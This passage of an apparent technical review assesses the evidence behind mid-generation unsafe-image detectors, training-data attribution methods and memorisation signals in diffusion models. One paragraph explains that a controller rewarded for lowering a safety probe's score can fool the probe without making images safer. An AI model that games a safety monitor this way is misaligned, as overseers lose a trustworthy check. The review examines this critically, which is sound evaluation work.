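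IGD's accuracy at different steps also suggests that it responds to the prompt. On ordinary unsafe prompts, accuracy was 91% at step 5, fell to 81% at step 15, and rose to 90% at step 50. If the detector relied on the emerging picture, its accuracy at step 5 should have been among the lowest.

Liu and colleagues' detector, Wukong, provides better evidence about images. It takes features from inside the network at step 10 of 50 and uses the generator's attention weights to compare regions of the image with words for seven kinds of harm. A vision-language model labelled the finished image for each combination of prompt and seed. Wukong's accuracy was 95% on the researchers' own dataset, 86% on I2P and 92% on a third collection, while the best text filters reached about 75%. The researchers added COCO captions to the test data, which probably raised these figures because such captions are easy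 to recognise as safe.

The detector in Wang and colleagues' InGuard system classifies the clean-image estimate after 44 to 50% of the steps. Its F1 was only 0.3 to 1.7 percentage points below that of a similar classifier applied to finished images, so waiting until the end would have improved detection very little for the generators and harms they tested.

| Detector | Input | When it checks | What counts as a positive case |
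|---|---|---|---|
| FlowGuard | Rough picture of the latent | Step 20 of 50 in the main test | Unsafe finished image |
| CSTI | Differences in activations with and without the prompt | Steps 5, 10 and 15 of 50 | Unsafe prompt |
| IGD | Noise estimate | Step 5 of 50 | Unsafe prompt |
| Wukong | Features inside the network | Step 10 of 50 | Unsafe finished image |
| InGuard | Clean-image estimate | About halfway | Unsafe finished image |

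Prompt labels make sense for some policies. A service may want to refuse anyone who asks for explicit images, even if the generator would have failed to produce one, and Li and colleagues argue that unsuccessful attacks can still degrade the output. Under such a policy, everything that determines Y is available before the first step, so CSTI should be compared with prompt filters. On SDXL, CSTI caught 95% of unsafe prompts at a 5% false positive rate, while the best of three prompt filters caught 42%.

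When a detector is meant to stop unsafe images, scoring it against prompt labels rewards it for blocking harmless ones. Wang and colleagues found that prompt classifiers flagged 35 to 49% of the requests that produced safe images, in a test set with many deliberately risky prompts. The choice of label also affects how detectors rank. When Li and colleagues scored Wukong on unsafe prompts, it averaged between 76% and 87%, well below CSTI. But Wukong was built to detect unsafe images, so some of its apparent misses may have been prompts it correctly passed because their images were harmless.

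Image labels can also differ between studies. The instructions for FlowGuard's training labels count an image as unsafe if there is any reasonable doubt, while InGuard's count ambiguous images as safe. The same borderline image could therefore be labeled unsafe in one study and safe in the other.

### When the generator changes

These studies provide good individual-level evidence, about finished images for FlowGuard, Wukong and InGuard and about prompts for CSTI and IGD.

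The evidence on transfer to new generators is weaker. Of the five, only FlowGuard applied a frozen safety classifier to generators outside its training data. CSTI needs a new detector for each generator, so its consistent results on five generators show that the method works repeatedly, but not that a detector fitted to one generator works on another.

A drop in a detector's recall can make a generator look safer than it is, and FlowGuard's results show how large the effect could be. Suppose a service replaces Stable Diffusion 3 with Stable Diffusion 3.5, half the images from each model are unsafe, and the detector's false positive rate is 8% for both. The share of flagged images would fall from 48% to about 37%.

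None of the five studies compares the effects of several interventions on a detector's flags with their effects on finished images, so there is no trial-level evidence for any of these detectors. Li and colleagues tested only unmodified generators. Yang, Shi and colleagues included concept erasure, which alters a generator so that it no longer produces a certain kind of content, but only as a rival defence, and they did not run IGD on the altered models to check its errors. Liu and colleagues left such methods out of their experiments, and Yang and colleagues tested no safety fine-tunes, erasure methods or new samplers on a fixed generator.

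Concept erasure could easily change a detector's error rates. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (2025) assumes in a theoretical argument that some information about an erased concept remains in the model. If so, a detector based on activations might keep flagging runs that now end in harmless images. Erasure might also shift the activations enough that the detector misses runs that still end in explicit images.

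InGuard comes closest to testing a detector under intervention. Before generation begins, it edits the numerical representation of risky prompts to remove unsafe concepts, and its detector then checks the edited run halfway through. The edits alone turned 30 to 68% of unsafe images into safe ones, depending on the generator. But Wang and colleagues report safety for the whole system, which combines prompt screening, editing and detection, so a high score does not show that the detector is as accurate on edited runs as on ordinary ones.

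An intervention can also be trained to lower the proxy's score. *Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning* (Han and Lee, 2026) uses runs from an unmodified generator to train a probe that predicts how unsafe a clean-image estimate looks. It then trains a controller that adjusts the noise estimate during generation, and rewards it for lowering the probe's score. The controller can lower the score by making the image safer or by steering the latent towards states where the probe is wrong. The probe's labels are also imperfect, because they come from estimates that average over many possible images.

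Han and Lee partly guard against this by also penalising the controller when standard image checkers find the finished picture unsafe. This check matters more here than in ordinary detection because a probe that is accurate on runs the controller hasn't altered may fail once training has rewarded the controller for lowering the probe's score. A lower score is therefore weak evidence that the image is safer.

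### Images that nobody sees

Because early stopping leaves no image to label, a detector's error rates are hard to measure once it is in use.

Suppose a service receives 10,000 requests and its detector stops 600 of them. Reviewers label all 9,400 finished images and find 20 unsafe ones, so they know that about 0.2% of the released images were unsafe. They cannot tell from these records how many of the 600 stopped runs would have produced unsafe images. If none would have, the detector caught 0 of 20 unsafe images and raised 600 false alarms. If all would have, it caught 600 of 620, or 97%, with no false alarms.

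Suppose the developer then fine-tunes the generator, and in the next 10,000 requests the detector stops 300 runs and reviewers again find 20 unsafe images. The total number of unsafe images, including those that the stopped runs would have produced, was between 20 and 620 before the fine-tune and between 20 and 320 after it. The total may have fallen, stayed the same or risen, and adding more reviewers and more finished images would not show which.

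The gap also affects retraining. If a developer trains the next detector only on finished images, the training data will include few of the unsafe images that the current detector is best at catching, and the new detector could get worse at catching them. Labelling every stopped run as unsafe would instead train the new detector to repeat the current one's false alarms.

Wang and colleagues avoid the missing outcomes by also generating every image without the guardrail, but their headline safety rate has a related weakness. It counts every stopped request as safe, so a system that stopped everything would score 100%. InGuard scores about 98 to 99%. They also report how often InGuard blocks or alters harmless requests (2.6 to 4.5%), but count only requests where both the prompt and the original image were safe. Blocking a risky prompt that would have produced a harmless image therefore counts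 as a success in the first measure and does not appear in the second.

A service can recover the missing labels by letting a random sample of flagged runs finish and withholding the images from users. This uses some of the computation that stopping early would save, and someone has to look at the images.

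## Tracing an output to training data through denoising steps

A developer whose generator produces unsafe images may want to know which training images to remove. Data attribution methods score training images to estimate whether the generator would have been less likely to produce a given output if it had trained without particular images. The final outcome Y is the resulting change in that output's probability.

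Even for a developer who can afford to retrain, it is hard to calculate p(x), the probability of generating image x, because many paths from noise can end at the same image and p(x) adds them all up. Mlodozeniec, Immer and colleagues (2024), in *Influence Functions for Scalable Data Attribution in Diffusion Models*, explain that an exact calculation exists for deterministic sampling, but that it generally gives a different answer from the probability under a random sampler. They consider three substitutes:

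- **The denoising loss**, ℓ(x), is the average over diffusion times t and noise ε of the squared error ‖ε̂(xₜ, t) − ε‖², where ε̂ is the network's noise estimate.
- **The evidence lower bound (ELBO)** uses the same errors with different weights. If ℓₜ(x) is the average error at time t, then log p(x) ≥ C − Σₜ wₜ ℓₜ(x), where C does not depend on the network.
- **The probability of the sampled path** is p(x_T) · ∏ₜ p(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ), calculated along the noisy states that the sampler actually passed through.

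Each of these can change while p(x) stays the same. A bound can loosen, and one path to an image can become less likely while others become more likely.

### Influence scores and the test for them

An influence function estimates the effect of removing a training image from the slope and curvature of the loss. When training has converged, the N training images pull the parameters θ in directions that cancel out. Removing image j upsets this balance, and the parameters shift by about (1/N) · H⁻¹∇ℓ(xⱼ). Here ∇ℓ(xⱼ) is the gradient of the loss on image j, and H (the Hessian) is the matrix that describes how the average training loss curves. If m(x) is the chosen measurement on the generated image, such as its denoising loss, the predicted change in m is

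τⱼ(x) = (1/N) · ∇m(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(xⱼ)

Suppose a model learns only the average of the numbers 1, 2 and 6 by minimising squared error. Its parameter is 3, the curvature is 2, and the gradient for the number 6 is 2 × (3 − 6) = −6. The formula predicts that removing the 6 shifts the parameter by (1/3) × (−6/2) = −1. The real shift is −1.5, from 3 to 1.5. The formula is a straight-line approximation, so it is most accurate when the removed data are a small part of the total.

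For a network with 38 million parameters, H has more than 10¹⁵ entries. TRAK, a method developed for classifiers, avoids working with a matrix this large. It uses a random projection to compress each gradient to a few thousand or tens of thousands of numbers, then builds a substitute for H from the compressed gradients.

The usual test of such scores is the linear datamodeling score (LDS). Researchers draw M random subsets of the training data, typically half of it each time, and train new models on each subset. For subset k, the predicted change gₖ is the sum of τⱼ over the images left out, and the actual value mₖ is the measurement on x averaged over the models trained on that subset. Then

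LDS = Spearman correlation of (g₁, …, g_M) with (m₁, …, m_M)

The Spearman correlation compares only the order of the values. If a method predicts that five models will rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and they actually rank 2, 1, 4, 3, 5, the score is 0.8, or 80%. The test takes a lot of compute because it requires training many models. For each of their benchmarks on CIFAR, a dataset of small photographs, Mlodozeniec and colleagues trained 500 models, using five random seeds for each of 100 random halves of the training data.

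The LDS is a form of trial-level association. Each random half is one intervention, and the score measures whether larger predicted effects go with larger real ones. But the measured outcome is usually the denoising loss, so a high LDS is weak evidence about the finished image unless the loss is a valid proxy for it.

Random halves are also a narrow set of interventions. Suppose 500 of 5,000 training images show one artist's work. A random half will contain about 250 of them, and 95% of random halves will contain between 229 and 271. A developer who wants to remove the artist's influence would delete all 500, a case the LDS never tests.

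### Attribution one step at a time

In 2023, Georgiev and colleagues adapted TRAK to score training images separately for each denoising step. They wanted to know which training images shaped the completion distribution at step t, which is the range of finished images still possible from xₜ. They used the clean-image estimate in place of real completions, added noise to it again, and measured how well the network removed that noise.

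The influential training images changed as the picture took shape. In a run that produced a horse, the images that counted most in favour of the outcome began to show horses as the horse emerged. Once it was settled that the picture would show a horse, the images that counted most against the outcome also showed horses. Georgiev and colleagues suggest that by then only details such as the horse's colour were still undecided.

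To validate the scores, the researchers retrained models on 100 random halves of CIFAR-10 and of MS COCO, a set of captioned photographs. TRAK predicted the results at every step they checked, while image similarity, measured in raw pixels or by CLIP, did not do so consistently. Although they did retrain the models, they saved computation by calculating the "actual" outcome from the clean-image estimate too, so they were checking one proxy against another. If an early estimate is a blur unlike any image the generator could finish, the prediction and the outcome share the same fault, and the LDS cannot reveal it.

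Their second test did use finished images. For each of 50 samples, they removed the 200, 500 or 1,000 training images with the highest scores at t = 400 and retrained the model. Starting from the sample's state at t = 400, they generated 5,000 completions with the original model and another 5,000 with the retrained model used only from t = 400 to t = 300. Removing TRAK's highest-scoring images shifted the distribution of completions more than removing the most similar images did. This is good evidence that the scores identify images that matter in that interval. However, a developer who deletes data and retrains gets a model that differs at every step, including the steps that led to the state at t = 400.

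They also removed the training images with the highest scores at t = 300, retrained the model, and regenerated whole images from the same random seeds. The comparison is meaningful because two models trained on the same data tend to turn the same seed into similar images. Across 60 samples, the results suggested that the images TRAK found affected the full run.

Regenerating the whole image is the most relevant of these tests because it examines the output itself, but it has two weaknesses. Pixel distance counts any change, so moving a horse to the other side of the picture could count as a larger change than removing the detail that made an image unsafe. And if one seed no longer produces an image, another seed might, so the model has not necessarily become less likely to produce it.

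### Better predictions without a reason

In *Intriguing Properties of Data Attribution on Diffusion Models*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2023) tried replacing the denoising loss in TRAK with other functions, some without theoretical justification. The table gives results for images generated by a model trained on CIFAR-2, a set of 5,000 pictures from two CIFAR-10 classes. Each score used 1,000 timesteps.

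| Function used to compute the scores | LDS |
|---|---|
| Denoising loss, ‖ε̂ − ε‖² | 15.46% |
| ELBO | 5.80% |
| Squared output, ‖ε̂‖² | 23.94% |

The squared output measures the size of the network's estimate, whether or not the estimate is correct. All three scores measure how well a method predicted changes in the denoising loss, so the ELBO's low score does not mean it is a poor guide to likelihood. But it is strange that the squared output predicted changes in the loss better than the loss itself did.

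The gradient of the loss multiplies the sensitivity of the network's output to its parameters by the error, ε̂ − ε, which is the output minus the random noise. The researchers also tried weighting these two terms unequally. Giving more weight to either one improved the LDS, and the equal weighting that corresponds to the true loss did worst. Zheng and colleagues suspect that the error term obscures useful information about the network's sensitivity, but they offer no theory. They named their method D-TRAK.

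D-TRAK also did better than TRAK in a retraining test. For each of 60 generated samples, the model was retrained without the 1,000 highest-scoring training images, and the sample was regenerated from the same seed. On CIFAR-2, the median pixel distance from the original was 8.97 with D-TRAK and 5.90 with TRAK. D-TRAK also caused larger changes on CelebA, a set of faces, and ArtBench-2, a set of paintings in two styles.

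D-TRAK predicts well on several datasets, though no mechanism explains why. Medicine's levels of evidence suggest that this counts for more than a rationale without predictive success, such as the plausible mechanism behind the drugs in CAST, which killed patients. But a rationale helps to predict where else results will hold. Mlodozeniec and colleagues object that D-TRAK's designers optimised it directly for the LDS, so its score on that benchmark may be inflated. Its gains in the retraining test make it unlikely that this is the whole explanation.

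Lin, Tao and colleagues (2024) later offered a partial rationale in *Diffusion Attribution Score*. They argue that the loss compares each model with the correct answer, when the aim is to compare two models with each other. Suppose the true noise is 3, the original model estimates 2 and the retrained model estimates 4. Both have a squared error of 1, so the loss is the same even though the output has doubled. The squared output does change, from 4 to 16. But it would not change if the output went from 2 to −2, so Lin and colleagues propose directly estimating the squared difference between the two models' outputs, a method they call DAS.

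Lin and colleagues tested the argument on finished images. They removed 1,000 random training images, retrained, and regenerated 60 images. The pixel distance between the old and new images had a correlation of 0.257 with the change in loss and 0.485 with the change in the network's output. With only 60 pairs, the 95% intervals run from about 0 to 0.48 for the loss and from 0.26 to 0.66 for the output, so the gap between the two is uncertain. Even the change in output accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in how much the images changed. They still used changes in the loss as the outcome in their LDS tests, to keep the comparison with D-TRAK fair.

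Mlodozeniec and colleagues cast further doubt on the idea that the squared output is special. They used a more accurate approximation of H and trained their models for longer, because they found that Zheng and colleagues had stopped training too early. With these changes, scores based on the ordinary denoising loss beat D-TRAK in every setting they tested. The squared output may therefore have been compensating for a crude approximation elsewhere in the calculation. D-TRAK's results justify using it on models and removals like those tested, but are weak evidence that it will work on others.

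### Errors that the LDS does not penalise

Mlodozeniec and colleagues also found problems with influence functions, including their own. Using the loss to predict changes in the ELBO worked better than using the ELBO itself. To find out why, they examined individual diffusion times and found that losses at noisier times (higher t) were good proxies for losses at less noisy ones. In some cases, the loss at a noisier time predicted the change in loss at a given t much better than the loss at that same t did.

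This pattern depended on the intervention. The researchers repeated the experiment on CIFAR-2, but halved the selected images' weight in training instead of removing them. Losses at noisier times were still correlated with losses at less noisy ones, but negatively. The same reversal appeared in the measured losses of the retrained models, so errors in the influence scores cannot be the whole cause. Someone who had validated the proxy by deleting images would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the effect of giving them less weight.

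Influence functions also overstate how often removing training data lowers the loss on a generated image. When the researchers removed random halves of the training data, the scores predicted that this loss would rise and fall about equally often, but it nearly always rose. On CIFAR-2, the losses at t = 1, 50 and 100 rose every time.

The formula makes this error almost unavoidable. At the end of training, the gradients of all the training images sum to zero, so their influence scores do too. If the formula predicts an effect of +5 for removing one half of the data, it must predict −5 for removing the other half. In practice, both removals can make the model worse, because each leaves it with less data. The LDS does not penalise this error, because adding the same amount to every actual result does not change their order.

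The scores still identify influential images. For five generated samples, the researchers removed the 2% or 10% of training images with the highest scores and retrained the model. The loss on the samples rose more than when they removed the images chosen by TRAK or D-TRAK. Mlodozeniec and colleagues conclude that influence functions are useful for exploration and for curating data, but not where the predicted numbers must be accurate, as in a copyright dispute.

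### When the target stops moving

Their most troubling finding was that Y itself, the log-probability of a generated image, hardly changed whichever half of the data they removed, once the training set was large enough. Models trained on different subsets almost always assigned the higher probability to the same image in a pair. The denoising loss and the ELBO levelled off in the same way, and the models generated nearly identical images from the same seed.

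If Y barely varies, an attribution method has little to predict. The LDS uses only ranks, so it treats a tiny difference between two retrained models like a large one. Some of the tiny differences come from the random seeds used in training, so even a perfect method could get a low score. This may partly explain why methods score lower on larger datasets. With 100 timesteps, D-TRAK's LDS on generated images is 25.7% for CIFAR-2 and 16.1% for CIFAR-10, which has ten times as many images.

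The training data can still matter despite this finding. Suppose a model learns what a horse looks like from 1,000 photographs, and any 500 would be enough. Removing a random half would hardly make a given horse image less likely, but a model trained on none of them might never draw a horse. The photographs are therefore jointly responsible for the image, even though testing any random half would show almost no effect. Copied training images are an exception, because a few nearly identical pictures can account for the whole output.

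The question therefore needs to specify a removal that someone might carry out, such as deleting every image of a certain kind. Adding up scores for individual images may poorly predict the effect of such a removal, because it assumes that each image's effect does not depend on whether similar images remain.

### Attribution without a model

If models trained on different data end up alike, it may be possible to attribute an image without examining the model at all. Zhao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Nonparametric Data Attribution for Diffusion Models*, do this by comparing small patches of the generated image with patches of the training images. Their method, NDA, starts from the formula for an ideal denoiser, which averages the training data and gives more weight to whatever lies closest to the noisy input. For a noisy patch xₜ, the weight of a training patch u is proportional to

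exp(−‖xₜ − √aₜ · u‖² / 2(1 − aₜ))

where aₜ is the share of the signal that remains at diffusion time t. NDA adds noise to the finished image at t = 100, 200, 300, 400 and 500, and for each training image adds up the weights of the 100 best-matching patches at each location. Noisier states contributed almost nothing useful in the researchers' tests.

The table compares NDA with other methods on generated CIFAR-2 images. All the scores measure how well a method predicts changes in the denoising loss.

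| Method | Needs the model | LDS |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP similarity | No | 4.0% |
| NDA | No | 15.9% |
| TRAK | Yes | 5.8% with 10 timesteps, 15.9% with 100 |
| D-TRAK | Yes | 18.8% with 10 timesteps, 25.7% with 100 |
| DAS | Yes | 20.9% with 10 timesteps, 30.7% with 100 |

Zhao and colleagues say that NDA closely matches methods that use the model's gradients, but they compare it with the 10-timestep versions of these methods. The best of these scores is a correlation of 0.31, and IQWiG classes anything up to 0.7 as low. Randomness in retraining lowers all the scores, so they somewhat understate how good the methods are.

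When the researchers removed the 1,000 training images each method ranked as most influential and retrained the model, NDA did better than D-TRAK by pixel distance. The regenerated images had a median distance from the originals of 8.43 on CIFAR-2 and 14.38 on CelebA for NDA, compared with 7.68 and 13.18 for D-TRAK. But by CLIP similarity, D-TRAK's removals changed the images slightly more. Zheng and colleagues had also reported larger pixel distances for D-TRAK (8.97 and 15.07) in their own version of the test, so it is unclear which method is better at finding influential images.

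NDA never uses the model, so it gives the same scores for every model trained on the same data. Zhao and colleagues describe the result as a "principled guess" about how the data might have influenced an image. That could help an artist who has no access to a company's model. But a developer can't use NDA to check whether a safety fine-tune made a generator less dependent on certain images, because any given picture would get the same scores before and after.

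### Matching a concept

A single score for the whole image also cannot show what a training example contributed. For a generated watercolour of a dog, one example might account for the dog and another for the style. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Attributing How, Not Just Which*, present a method called CADT that scores one concept at a time:

1. It runs the network twice on the same noisy image, once with the concept in the prompt or label and once with a replacement, and subtracts the internal activations.
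2. It repeats this at several denoising steps and records how strong the difference is and how its direction changes from step to step.
3. It does the same for every training image and ranks them by how closely their records match that of the generated image, after adjusting for patterns common to the whole training set.

Zhang and colleagues evaluate the ranking mainly by precision, the share of top-ranked training images that show the concept. On paintings in five styles, 100% of CADT's top ten matched the style of the generated image, compared with 95% for DAS and 63% for D-TRAK. On CIFAR-100, whose classes are finer than the labels used in training, 22% of CADT's top five matched the exact class, compared with 19% for D-TRAK.

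One comparison makes the older methods look worse than they are. A model trained on blue triangles, blue circles and red circles was used to generate red triangles. CADT ranks training images separately for shape and colour, and its top ten matched the shape 92% of the time and the colour 94% of the time. D-TRAK matched the colour almost perfectly but the shape only 1% of the time. The training data contained no red triangles, so no training image could match both, and a method that produces a single ranking has to give up matches on shape or colour.

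A method can achieve high precision by finding images of a concept, as an ordinary image classifier can, even if those images did not cause the output. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on paintings, then searched the paintings for the source of a cat or dog in a generated picture. CADT's top result contained the right animal for only 30% of pictures in the five-style set. The researchers suggest that Stable Diffusion had already learned about cats and dogs before the fine-tuning. If so, removing every painting of a cat might not have changed the generated cats, yet a method that found all those paintings would still have scored 100%.

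A test with deliberately wrong labels comes closer to measuring causation. The researchers labelled some animal pictures as plants before training, so these pictures influenced what the model learned to draw as a plant. Where the mislabelled animals were the right answer, they made up 38% of CADT's top five results and 36% of D-TRAK's. Replacing CADT's mathematically justified way of comparing records with plain cosine similarity raised its figure to 53%. As with D-TRAK, the version with less theoretical justification predicted better.

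Zhang and colleagues chose not to use the LDS, partly because it requires so much computation. They also argue that a random half of the data often keeps enough examples of a common concept to preserve it, which makes the removed examples look unimportant. This is a fair criticism of random halves but not of retraining in general, and they agree that retraining would be a useful complement. An appendix describes two retraining experiments on ukiyo-e and post-impressionist paintings.

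In one experiment they deleted all the paintings in one style, retrained, and compared the result with deleting the same number of paintings at random from both styles. They measured the denoising error on new pictures at matched noisy states:

Δ = (extra error on the deleted style) − (extra error on the other style)

where "extra" means beyond the error after random deletion. Δ was positive for both styles, at about 0.0013 and 0.0015, so deleting a style mainly hurt the model's performance on that style. Unlike a random half, this is a removal that a developer might make, and it had a specific effect. But the experiment did not use CADT's scores, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that it does not evaluate a ranking.

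In the other experiment, they deleted the paintings with the highest CADT scores. Compared with random deletion, this changed the course of retraining more and shifted where the retrained models ended up. They measured training loss and model parameters, not finished images, and did not compare CADT with TRAK, D-TRAK or DAS.

The control was also weak. It deleted random paintings balanced across the two styles, which preserves the mix of styles. Deleting CADT's top choices may change that mix, and the other experiment had already shown that removing one style changes the model. Choosing paintings by their style labels might therefore have had the same effect as choosing them with CADT. A better control would delete random paintings in the same style proportions as CADT's choices, then regenerate the original pictures from the same seeds.

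## Early signs that a model is copying a training image

Tracing an output to its source is easiest when the output nearly duplicates one training image, because anyone who has that image can confirm the match. Text-to-image models sometimes produce such copies, especially of images that appear many times in the training data. *Detecting, Explaining, and Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) found a signal that predicts copying as early as the first denoising step. It also tried to reduce copying by lowering the signal, which provides evidence about whether changing the signal affects copying. There is no comparable evidence for the detectors of unsafe images.

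### The signal

A prompt usually gives a different picture for each random seed. With some prompts, however, every seed leads to the same training image, as if the starting noise hardly mattered. Wen and colleagues measured the prompt's influence with the difference that guidance exaggerates, which is the noise estimate with the prompt minus the estimate without it. Averaged over the first k steps, the signal is

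d = (1/k) · Σ ‖ε̂(xₜ, prompt) − ε̂(xₜ, no prompt)‖

where ‖·‖ is the length of the vector. The generator computes both estimates anyway, so the signal costs almost nothing.

The researchers compared 500 memorised prompts with 2,000 ordinary ones. Each cell below gives the AUC (the chance that a random memorised prompt scores higher than a random ordinary one), followed by the true positive rate when 1% of ordinary prompts are flagged.

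| Images per prompt | First step | First 10 steps | By the last step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.960, 76% | 0.989, 94% | 0.989, 93% |
| 4 | 0.990, 91% | 0.998, 98% | 0.996, 98% |
| 32 | 0.996, 95% | 0.999, 99% | 0.998, 99% |

An alternative method, which checks whether any of 32 finished images closely resemble one another, caught only 53% of cases and took 79 seconds, compared with 0.2 seconds for one measurement at the first step.

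Later tests show how much the result depends on the model and the ordinary prompts. *Understanding and Mitigating Memorization in Generative Models via Sharpness of Probability Landscapes* (Jeon, Kim and No, 2024) used a different set of ordinary prompts. With one image and one step, the signal detected 90% of memorised prompts on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 74% on version 2.0. The signal did less well in *Rethinking Memorization Mitigation in Diffusion Models* (Joo, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which set the first-step detector to flag 5% of ordinary prompts and applied a remedy only to flagged prompts. This reduced copying by 59% as much as treating every prompt did, which suggests that the detector missed many memorised prompts.

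Memorised prompts are also rare in normal use. If one prompt in 10,000 were memorised, a detector with the first-step, single-image rates in the table would flag 76 of the 100 memorised prompts in every million, and about 10,000 ordinary ones. A service that slightly alters flagged images can tolerate these false alarms more easily than one that refuses to produce the images.

### What counts as memorised

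The 500 prompts come from a list that Ryan Webster published in 2023. Wen and colleagues describe three kinds:

- **Matching verbatim:** the output reproduces the training image that had this caption.
- **Retrieval verbatim:** the output reproduces a training image that had a different caption.
- **Template verbatim:** the output partly resembles a training image, but colours or styles may vary.

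The paper reports that the generated and training images scored above 0.7 for similarity on SSCD, a network trained to recognise copies. It simply assumes that the ordinary prompts were not memorised. If some were, the detector would probably look worse than it is, because correct detections would count as false alarms.

As with CSTI, each label applies to a whole prompt, so a high AUC does not show that the signal can predict which seeds will produce a copy. This matters because these prompts do not always produce close matches. In Joo and colleagues' tests on 500 such prompts, the average SSCD similarity was only about 0.55, though 388 of the prompts were template cases, which SSCD tends to score too low.

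The signal also cannot identify which image was copied, because its formula does not include a training image. In *From Modes to Memories*, López Amado, Fumero and Locatello (2026) compared 94 memorised images with 94 other training images, and the signal separated the two groups almost perfectly (AUC 0.999). But when they shuffled captions among the memorised images, the signal did not reliably separate true pairs from false ones. The AUC was 0.606 for whole-image copies and 0.184 for template copies, where guessing gives 0.5. The template figure is probably so low because most of the shuffled captions belonged to whole-image copies, which produce a stronger signal.

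The paper's own method does use the image. It feeds the image through the denoiser repeatedly at a fixed noise level, and finds the highest level at which the image survives. Comparing the results with and without the caption gave AUCs of 0.908 and 0.939 on the same two tests.

### Why copying shows so early

Kim, Kim and Lee (2025), in *How Diffusion Models Memorize*, explain how a copy can appear when the network has seen only noise and a prompt. Without the prompt, an ideal network can do little better than predict the average training image, μ. With a memorised prompt, it can predict the training image itself, x*. Substituting these into the formula for the clean-image estimate gives a first-step signal of about

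√(aₜ / (1 − aₜ)) · ‖x* − μ‖

An ordinary prompt fits many images, so the network predicts their average, which is usually closer to μ. Suppose images are single numbers with an overall average of μ = 0. The prediction is 8 away from μ for a prompt that always leads to 8, but only 1 away for a prompt that leads equally often to 8 or −6.

This account also suggests that the signal could raise false alarms. A prompt for a plain red square, for example, allows little variety, so it could produce a strong signal even if the model copied no particular image.

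The gap between the two clean-image estimates has a different meaning at the end of the run. If g is the guidance scale, the final image differs from the training image by

(estimate with prompt − x*) + (g − 1) · (estimate with prompt − estimate without prompt)

With g = 7, any remaining gap between the two estimates is multiplied by six, so they normally have to agree by the last step for the model to copy a training image faithfully. Agreement alone does not prove copying, because both estimates could have converged on a new image.

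Jeon and colleagues offer an explanation based on sharpness. They treat the model's log-probability as a landscape in which a memorised image is a narrow peak. The noise estimates give the slope of this landscape, so the signal measures how much the prompt changes the slope. If the distributions with and without the prompt are both bell-shaped, have the same centre and vary along the same directions, the expected squared difference in slope is

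Σᵢ (kᵢ′ − kᵢ)² / kᵢ′

where kᵢ is 1 divided by the variance in direction i without the prompt, and kᵢ′ is the same quantity with it. A prompt that cuts the variance from 1 to 0.01 in one direction adds 99²/100, or about 98. Cutting it only to 0.5 adds 0.5.

A new score based on this idea gives more weight to directions in which the prompt sharpens the peak most. With four images and only the first step, it detected 98% of memorised prompts on Stable Diffusion 1.4, compared with 94% for the original signal.

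At the first step, though, the original signal probably works mainly because of the shift in centre between the two distributions, which Kim and colleagues emphasise, rather than because of sharpness. If the centres differ, the formula gains a term for the distance between them. Early in generation, when aₜ is close to zero, that term is proportional to aₜ, while the sharpness term is proportional to aₜ² and is therefore much smaller.

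Asthana and Belagiannis (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models through Anisotropy of the Log-Probability*, argue that the signal's size is a poor indicator of memorisation at low noise, where the log-probability changes much faster in some directions than in others. In their test, the signal's values for memorised and ordinary prompts overlapped far more at the low-noise setting. But they gave the network pure noise with its noise-level input set to low, which does not happen in normal generation. Their result therefore does not contradict the good detection rates that Wen and colleagues found by the last step of real runs.

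### Does lowering the signal reduce copying?

Wen and colleagues first adjusted the prompt's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the prompt inside the model, to lower the first-step signal to a chosen target. They then generated the image as usual. They tested this on a Stable Diffusion model fine-tuned on 200 images repeated 200 times each, mixed with 120,000 others. Copying fell, and lower targets tended to reduce it more. But lower targets also made the images match their prompts less well, so some of the benefit may have come from weakening the prompt's meaning.

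In the second intervention, the researchers left an example out of a training update whenever its signal exceeded a threshold. This also reduced copying, and it lengthened training by about 10%. The result shows that the signal can find examples that the model is starting to memorise. It is weaker evidence that lowering the signal prevents copying, because skipping repeated images should reduce copying whether or not the signal plays a part in causing it.

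Jeon and colleagues adjusted the starting noise to reduce their sharpness score, without changing the prompt or the model. The outputs became less similar to the training images on both versions of Stable Diffusion, and they matched their prompts better than outputs from rival methods did. Because the prompt stayed the same, a weakened prompt cannot explain the drop in similarity.

Lowering the signal at the first step does not always keep it low. In *Broken Memories*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested both methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and found that many copies remained. In one example, a run with an adjusted prompt moved away from the training image at first and then drifted back. Wen and colleagues had reported that lowering the signal at the first step also lowered it later, but this effect is evidently not reliable enough to prevent copying. Huang and colleagues' method checks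 every step and corrects unusually large values or changes in the latent. They report that it left no image with an SSCD similarity above 0.5. They were evaluating competitors to their own method, but *MemBench* (2024), a benchmark for such methods, also found the existing methods inadequate for practical use.

Joo and colleagues ran the most informative experiment, which separated the signal's size from its direction. Their intervention changes the image generator's attention to each word in the prompt, and so alters both the length and direction of the guidance vector. At every step they calculated the vector with and without the intervention, then combined the length of one with the direction of the other.

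| Direction | Size | Average similarity to training image |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 0.547 |
| Original | Changed | 0.499 |
| Changed | Original | 0.343 |
| Changed | Changed | 0.346 |

Changing only the size reduced similarity by 0.048 (95% confidence interval 0.036 to 0.061), while changing only the direction reduced it by 0.203 (0.178 to 0.228). Every run started from the same noise as its counterparts, so the first-step signal in the third row matched the original model's, apart from rounding errors. Copying still fell substantially, so Y changed while S did not, which violates causal necessity. A developer who compared only the first-step signal would have concluded that the intervention had no effect.

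The researchers tested only the change in size that their intervention happened to cause. A larger cut might have had a larger effect, so the experiment does not show that size is unimportant.

Lowering the signal often reduces copying, but copying can return later in the run or fall without any change in the signal. These interventions are too few, and their models and thresholds too varied, to establish a trial-level association.

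### Looking for memories in particular neurons

If a few neurons stored each copied image, a developer could disable them instead of monitoring every run. *Finding NeMo* (2024) presents the first method for locating memorisation in individual neurons and reports that removing these neurons permanently reduces copying without harming image quality.

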